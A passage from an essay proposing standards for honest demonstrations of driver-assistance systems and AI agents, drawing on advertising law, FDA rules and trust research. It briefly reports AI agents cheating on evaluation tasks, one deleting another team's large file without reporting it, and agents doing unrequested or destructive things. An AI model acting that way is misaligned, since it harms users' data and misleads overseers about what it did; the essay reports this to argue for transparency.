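The FTC would find it harder to challenge clips that demonstrate driver assistance. Tesla could reply that drivers can avoid injury by following the instructions in the car and the manual to watch the road. The agency would also need evidence that the clips make injuries likely, and no study has yet measured whether they change how people drive, whereas in the Beck's case everyone already knew that drinking at the edge of a moving boat was dangerous.

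Britain's advertising industry has a more direct rule. Its code for non-broadcast advertising bars marketers from depicting a driving practice that people could copy if doing so is likely to encourage them to break the legal requirements of the Highway Code. Such a rule applies whether or not the footage is real or the driver's trip went well. It works because the law already defines how people must drive. No comparable law requires a developer to read an agent's commands or a patient to check a chatbot's answer, and it would often be reasonable to skip these checks. A regulator would therefore have no obvious standard for judging the presenter.

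An American ban on truthful footage might also violate the First Amendment. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertisements, but since *Central Hudson* (1980) the government has had to show that any restriction on truthful advertising for lawful products directly serves a substantial public interest and is no broader than necessary. Requiring a company to add a few seconds in which the presenter checks the work would be easier to defend than banning the clip, though a court would still require a good reason.

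A lawful advertisement can still expose a company to damages if someone gets hurt. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks Tesla risks liability if its marketing leads older drivers to trust the software too much, and cites the *Benavides* verdict as a possible precedent. A truthful clip of a driver who isn't watching the road could become evidence in a trial, as Musk's statements did in *Benavides*, even if no regulator could have stopped the company from posting it.

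## What would a responsible demonstration show?

A company can obey every advertising law and still publish a video in which nobody checks the system's work, so a responsible demonstration would have to meet a higher standard than the law sets. Driver education, drug advertising and research on trust in AI offer ideas for that standard.

### What balance means in practice

After the experiment with DriveAssist and AutonoDrive, the American motoring organisation AAA (2020) recommended that carmakers give customers balanced and technically accurate information, so that drivers know what to expect on the road. It also asked dealers to educate buyers without overselling. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with Boston-area salespeople for six car brands, many of whom described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly. AAA does not explain how to measure balance, though, so a company could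 easily convince itself that its own video is balanced.

American drug advertisements must strike a fair balance between a medicine's benefits and its side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) added rules on how television and radio advertisements present the main risks. Companies must use plain language and make the spoken risks at least as easy to understand as the rest of the advertisement. On television, they must also show the risks on screen as they are spoken, in easily readable text. They may not distract viewers with sounds or images while presenting the risks. The AutonoDrive video's hurried account of the limitations would probably have broken these rules.

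The FDA explains that companies have good business reasons to present a product favorably, but those reasons don't lead them to explain its drawbacks clearly. The same is true of companies that sell AI systems. But a patient needs a doctor's prescription before taking an advertised drug, while anyone can install a coding agent a minute after watching a launch video.

The drug advertising rules have a mixed record. The FDA cites an analysis which found that television advertisements in 2016, like those in 2004, used emotional appeals and put benefits ahead of health information. Companies have had to follow the newer rules only since November 2024. A 1997 policy lets advertisers mention only the main risks in a broadcast and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. The US health department, HHS, says this policy confuses patients and wants to end it. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals,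 reported in 2026 that the FDA planned to propose requiring a detailed summary of side effects in every broadcast advertisement.

Adding more detail to a demonstration may not help viewers understand it. Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, randomly gave 1,119 American adults with rheumatoid arthritis or a related condition different handouts about an invented drug. People whose handout contained extra explanation of the warnings and side effects understood the side effects less well. An AI company that filled its launch video with captions could likewise make it harder to understand.

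Liao and Sundar offer a way to judge what belongs in the video. They set three conditions for a good cue to a system's trustworthiness: the maker uses it honestly, it reflects the system's real qualities, and it leads people to trust the system about as much as it deserves. Polished camerawork fails the second condition, but it may still persuade people. In a survey they cite of 2,500 people, respondents mentioned a website's design more often than any other feature when they judged its credibility.

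Researchers can test the third condition by changing the system's quality and measuring whether people's trust changes with it. A company could film a strong and a weak version of its agent in the same style. If viewers trusted both equally, they could not use the style of video to judge how reliable either version was.

Liao and Sundar also want the industry to favour cues that are expensive to produce, because companies with poor products will find them harder to fake. Measuring a success rate on 200 tasks announced in advance takes more work than choosing a clip from five attempts, and a company with a weak agent would gain little from publishing its success rate. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that the expense could put small companies at a disadvantage.

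### What to show and what to disclose

The table lists eight elements of a responsible demonstration. The last column gives the main support for each one.

| Element | Reason | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The supervision that the product requires | Viewers may copy the presenter | Experiment |
| Settings and permissions, and whether they are the defaults | Viewers can't see a sandbox on the screen | Argument |
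| Cuts and changes of speed | Viewers may think they watched the whole task | Rule |
| The number of attempts | Even a poor system usually produces one good clip | Argument |
| A success rate on comparable tasks | One success is a poor guide to the next task | Argument |
| One failure and how someone caught it | People catch more errors when they know where a system fails | Experiment |
| Executives' safeguards along with their habits | Viewers may copy the habit without the protection | Argument |
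| The same standard for reposted customer clips | The company chose to show them to its followers | Argument |

The experimental support is indirect. The driving experiment cannot isolate the effect of the demonstrator's posture, and the careful coworker on the simulated pig farm did not make players more careful on average. The evidence for showing a failure comes from a study in which people learned about an AI system's weak points rather than watching someone deal with a failure.

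The rule on cuts is also narrower than the table might suggest. The Colgate-Palmolive ruling forbids faked proof, and an honest recording with the waiting removed isn't fake. But the company can add a caption such as "42 minutes, shown in 8 seconds" at no cost, so that customers know how long they will wait.

A responsible demonstration shows the person actively supervising the system. For a car, viewers need to see the driver's eyes move to the mirrors and side streets, since a hand near the wheel doesn't prove the driver is paying attention. For a chatbot, the presenter could open a source and find the sentence that supports the answer. For a coding agent, the presenter would follow the vendor's current advice, which no longer includes approving every command.

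The caption on settings can be just as short. If a presenter has turned off approval prompts inside a container, "Prompts off, in a container, not the default" is enough to warn beginners against turning off prompts without a container. A company that would rather not show this caption can film the demonstration with the default settings.

### Publishing how often an agent fails

A success rate means little unless the company chooses the tasks before it sees the results. Suppose it picks 40 tasks similar to the one in its video, lets the agent try each once, and finds that 31 of the results need no correction. It can then report 31 out of 40. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, so printing "77.5%" would suggest false precision. Liao and Sundar mention that people tend to associate numerical explanations with intelligence, so a description of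 the tasks should accompany the number.

Someone also has to confirm that the successes are real. The US standards agency NIST looked for cheating in records of AI agents taking tests. One form of cheating is solving a task with information the agent would not have in the setting the test imitates, such as a published solution. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that its method could have missed others. A company that counts passed tests without checking for cheating could unknowingly report a success rate that is too high.

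Gray Swan, an AI security company, already publishes independent figures on cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents built on each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

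A launch video could hide even a difference that large by showing only an honest run. If an agent cheats 62.8% of the time, five independent runs have about a 90% chance of including at least one honest run (1 − 0.628^5 ≈ 0.90).

A dishonest run can also look like a success on video. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a software file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A video of the run would have shown a user asking for space and getting it.

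A vendor could link to such results beside its launch video but should not present them as a forecast of how often the agent will cheat a customer. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the tasks to measure cheating, and although Gray Swan calls them "ordinary", they may give an agent more opportunities to cheat than a normal working day would. The rate also leaves out honest mistakes, which may be more common.

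The figures are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even with these limits, customers would learn far more from an independent figure for cheating and the vendor's own success rate on comparable jobs than from a single clip.

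### A one-minute clip, shot by shot

Suppose a company launches a coding agent with a one-minute video about a developer who runs an online shop. The table compares a conventional version of the video with one that follows the standard.

| Seconds | Conventional clip | Rewritten clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | She asks the agent to add discount codes to the shop | The same request, with the caption "Default settings. No access to the live shop." |
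| 8–16 | Code races down the screen | The same footage, with the caption "42 minutes, shown in 8 seconds." |
| 16–24 | She takes her dog for a walk | The same footage |
| 24–40 | She returns and tries a code, and the price drops | The price drops. She opens the list of changed files and finds that the agent has also altered the delivery charges |
| 40–50 | Orders pour in | She undoes that change, runs the tests and approves the rest. A voice and a caption: "Her review took six minutes." |
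| 50–60 | The logo and a slogan, above small print about mistakes | The logo. A voice and a caption: "One of three filmed attempts. Of 40 similar jobs, 31 needed no correction." |

The developer still walks her dog, because the agent can't reach the live shop and so can do little harm while she is out. If it could, the company would have to remove that access or drop the shot. The spoken lines match the captions, as the FDA requires for drug risks in television ads, so a viewer who looks away still hears what the captions say.

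The example uses altered delivery charges because an unrequested change is likely to be a more typical failure than a deleted database. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from public posts. The site's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* reports that an AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, which roughly means doing more than the user wanted, and 17% as destructive actions. The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of cases. Nobody verified the reports, and people probably post about unusual failures more than dull ones.

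It also teaches viewers, as a crash would not, that a new feature can work while something else is wrong. The discount code works, so a developer who tried only that would have released the wrong delivery charges. Viewers see her find the mistake where they might not have looked.

Cutting about 26 seconds of celebration makes the company's claim about time saved more credible. If the job would have taken the developer a full day, she has still saved nearly all of it after a six-minute review. The conventional clip leaves an experienced customer wondering how long the review takes.

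### Executives and customers

An executive who talks about her own habits in an interview rarely has a script, so she can't recite a success rate, but she can add one sentence about what protects her. Altman's January story would have been much safer to copy if he had been able to say, "I let it run without asking, on a laptop with none of my files." Simo's hospital story already meets this part of the standard, because she said she raised ChatGPT's warning with her doctor before anyone acted on it.

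The sentence has to describe a safeguard that the audience could use. An executive whose security team reviews her agent's work should mention the team, since a freelancer who copies her will not have one. If she has no safeguard, she can say so, as Altman did when he described his habit as a lapse. The company should then keep that admission when it edits the interview.

Customers' clips are harder to present responsibly because the company did not film them and may not know the settings. It also can't disclose a meaningful number of attempts. When thousands of owners film their trips and a company reposts the best one, the selection is far more severe than choosing one success out of five. The company can ask the customer about the settings and put the missing information in the post, where people will see it with the clip.

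A caption can't fix some clips. A line about staying attentive would not have stopped viewers of Tesla's May 2024 repost from learning the thumbwheel trick. Tesla should not repost clips like that, but it could still repost one of a driver who takes over at a difficult junction.

The standard should also cover dealers' test drives. Singer and Jenness's participants found the in-person demonstration more useful than the booklet or the video, and it also relaxed them the most. A dealer who points out a side street that the car might miss, and checks it aloud, would use the format participants found most useful to teach drivers to keep checking the road themselves.

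### Testing the video before release

A company can test whether its video makes people careless. It could recruit developers who have never used the agent, give them all the same written warnings, and randomly assign half to watch the conventional clip and half the rewritten one. A week later, each developer would use the agent on a small project. The finished work would contain a planted error, such as the altered delivery charges, that anyone who opened the list of changed files would see.

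The outcome to measure is the share of participants who accept the error because they did not check. Logs can show who opened the changed files and who ran the tests. Participants who looked but missed the error belong in a separate count because they did supervise the agent, though poorly.

The company needs enough participants to detect a difference that matters. Suppose 20% of the people who saw the rewritten clip miss the error for want of checking, and the company wants to know whether the conventional clip raises this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is:

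*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 294

The 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that launches a product to millions of people can recruit 588 participants. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 people per group.

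A company could cheat by running a test that is too small. With 20 people in each group, it would find no significant difference about nine times in ten, even if the conventional clip raised the share of people who missed the error from 20% to 30%. The standard should require the company to rule out a harmful increase, rather than just fail to find one. If 20% of people missed the error in both groups of 294, the confidence interval would exclude any increase above about 6.5 percentage points. Before the test, the company should choose the largest increase it will accept. It should also publish every version it tried.

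A third group that watched no video would show whether the rewritten clip makes people more careful or the conventional one makes them less careful. Some projects should contain no error, to test whether either video leads people to reject good work. Participants also need a reason to care, such as a bonus for a correct project, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment may have lacked.

Drug researchers have run experiments of a similar size. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* (Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 2,125 people with acid reflux or high blood pressure were randomly shown one of ten websites for invented drugs. The websites differed in the type of video, such as a patient's testimonial, and in whether it included the risks. A questionnaire measured what people knew and thought about the drugs.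 An AI company can do better than a questionnaire, because it can record what people do with its product.

### What companies could object

A careful demonstration might scare people away from a system that would help them, much as low trust led the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study to reject correct diagnoses. AAA's advice to drivers is too cautious in this way. It tells them never to rely on driver assistance and to act as if the car did not have it. A driver who took this literally would have little reason to switch the system on.

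Showing a failure is the part of the demonstration most likely to cause this problem. If an agent fails once in 1,000 jobs, a video that spends a quarter of its length on a failure makes failures look much more common than they are. The success rate at the end corrects this impression for viewers who pay attention to it. For a very reliable product, the company could move the failure to a separate video for new users and keep only the check in the launch video. The test would show whether people had started to reject good work.

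Companies may also argue that they are selling autonomy, and that nobody would buy an agent after watching a video of someone reading a list of files. But the rewritten clip still shows 42 minutes of work that the developer did not have to do or watch. If the review takes almost as long as the job, the agent does not save much time, and customers will discover this within a week of buying it. The objection is stronger for systems whose main appeal is that they run unattended, such as an agent that works overnight. Even then, the video can end with somebody looking at the results the next morning.

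People also ignore disclosures. The notice about ChatGPT's mistakes had no clear effect on medical students, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra text could reduce understanding. The standard therefore depends mostly on what the presenter does, and the four short captions give only facts that footage can't convey. The details of the 40 jobs can go on a linked page for the minority who want them. Regulators seem to have reached a similar view of fine print. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* reported in June 2026 that the FDA, in its recent letters to drug advertisers, is paying more attention to an advertisement's overall impression.

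Competition is the hardest objection to answer. A company that publishes "31 of 40" may lose customers to a rival that publishes no figures and shows a flawless clip, even if the rival's agent is worse. Honesty could help the company later, since drivers in Beggiato and Krems's simulator eventually lost trust in a system that had been oversold to them. But those drivers had experienced the system's failures, and a rival whose customers rarely notice mistakes would not lose trust in the same way.

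A rule that binds every company removes most of this disadvantage, which is an argument for regulation or an industry agreement over individual promises. Such a rule need not cost much. The FDA estimated that its 2023 rule would cost the drug industry about $31 million a year, less than 1% of what companies spent on television advertisements for prescription drugs in 2020. Large customers could also help by asking vendors for a success rate on comparable jobs before signing a contract.

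If people knew that AI demonstrations had to meet an official standard, some might assume that any product they saw in one was safe. The FDA cites research in which some consumers made a similar mistake about drugs, believing that companies cannot advertise those with serious side effects. Companies should therefore not be able to put a badge on a video that meets the standard.

### Loosening the standard as systems improve

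The amount of checking in a demonstration should depend on the agent's measured failure rate and the cost of a failure. If checking a job costs $2 of someone's time and an undetected mistake costs $500, checking stops being worthwhile once the agent fails less than once in 250 jobs. A fixed standard would soon become outdated, since agents need less supervision on many tasks each year.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 250 jobs, a company would need about 750 consecutive comparable jobs without a failure (0.996^750 ≈ 0.05). It could then fairly show a presenter accepting such a job unchecked, with the test result in a caption. If a mistake would cost $50,000, the threshold is one failure in 25,000 jobs, and the company would need about 75,000 consecutive jobs without a failure. Demonstrations could therefore drop the check for a draft web page years before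 they drop it for a payment system.

The company should loosen the standard only for the kind of work and the version of the product it tested. When it launches a new model, or promotes the old one for a new purpose, the presenter should go back to checking the output until the company has new figures. Captions about settings, cuts and attempts can stay no matter how reliable the system becomes, because they take seconds and never make a good product look worse than it is.

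Driver assistance is different because the driver of a car sold as Level 2 must always watch the road. An advertisement should show the driver doing this even if the software makes only one serious mistake in 100,000 miles. Once regulators approve a version that lets the driver look away on certain roads, the manufacturer can film someone reading a book there. It should also show the driver putting the book down and taking back control when the car signals, since drivers will still have to do this.
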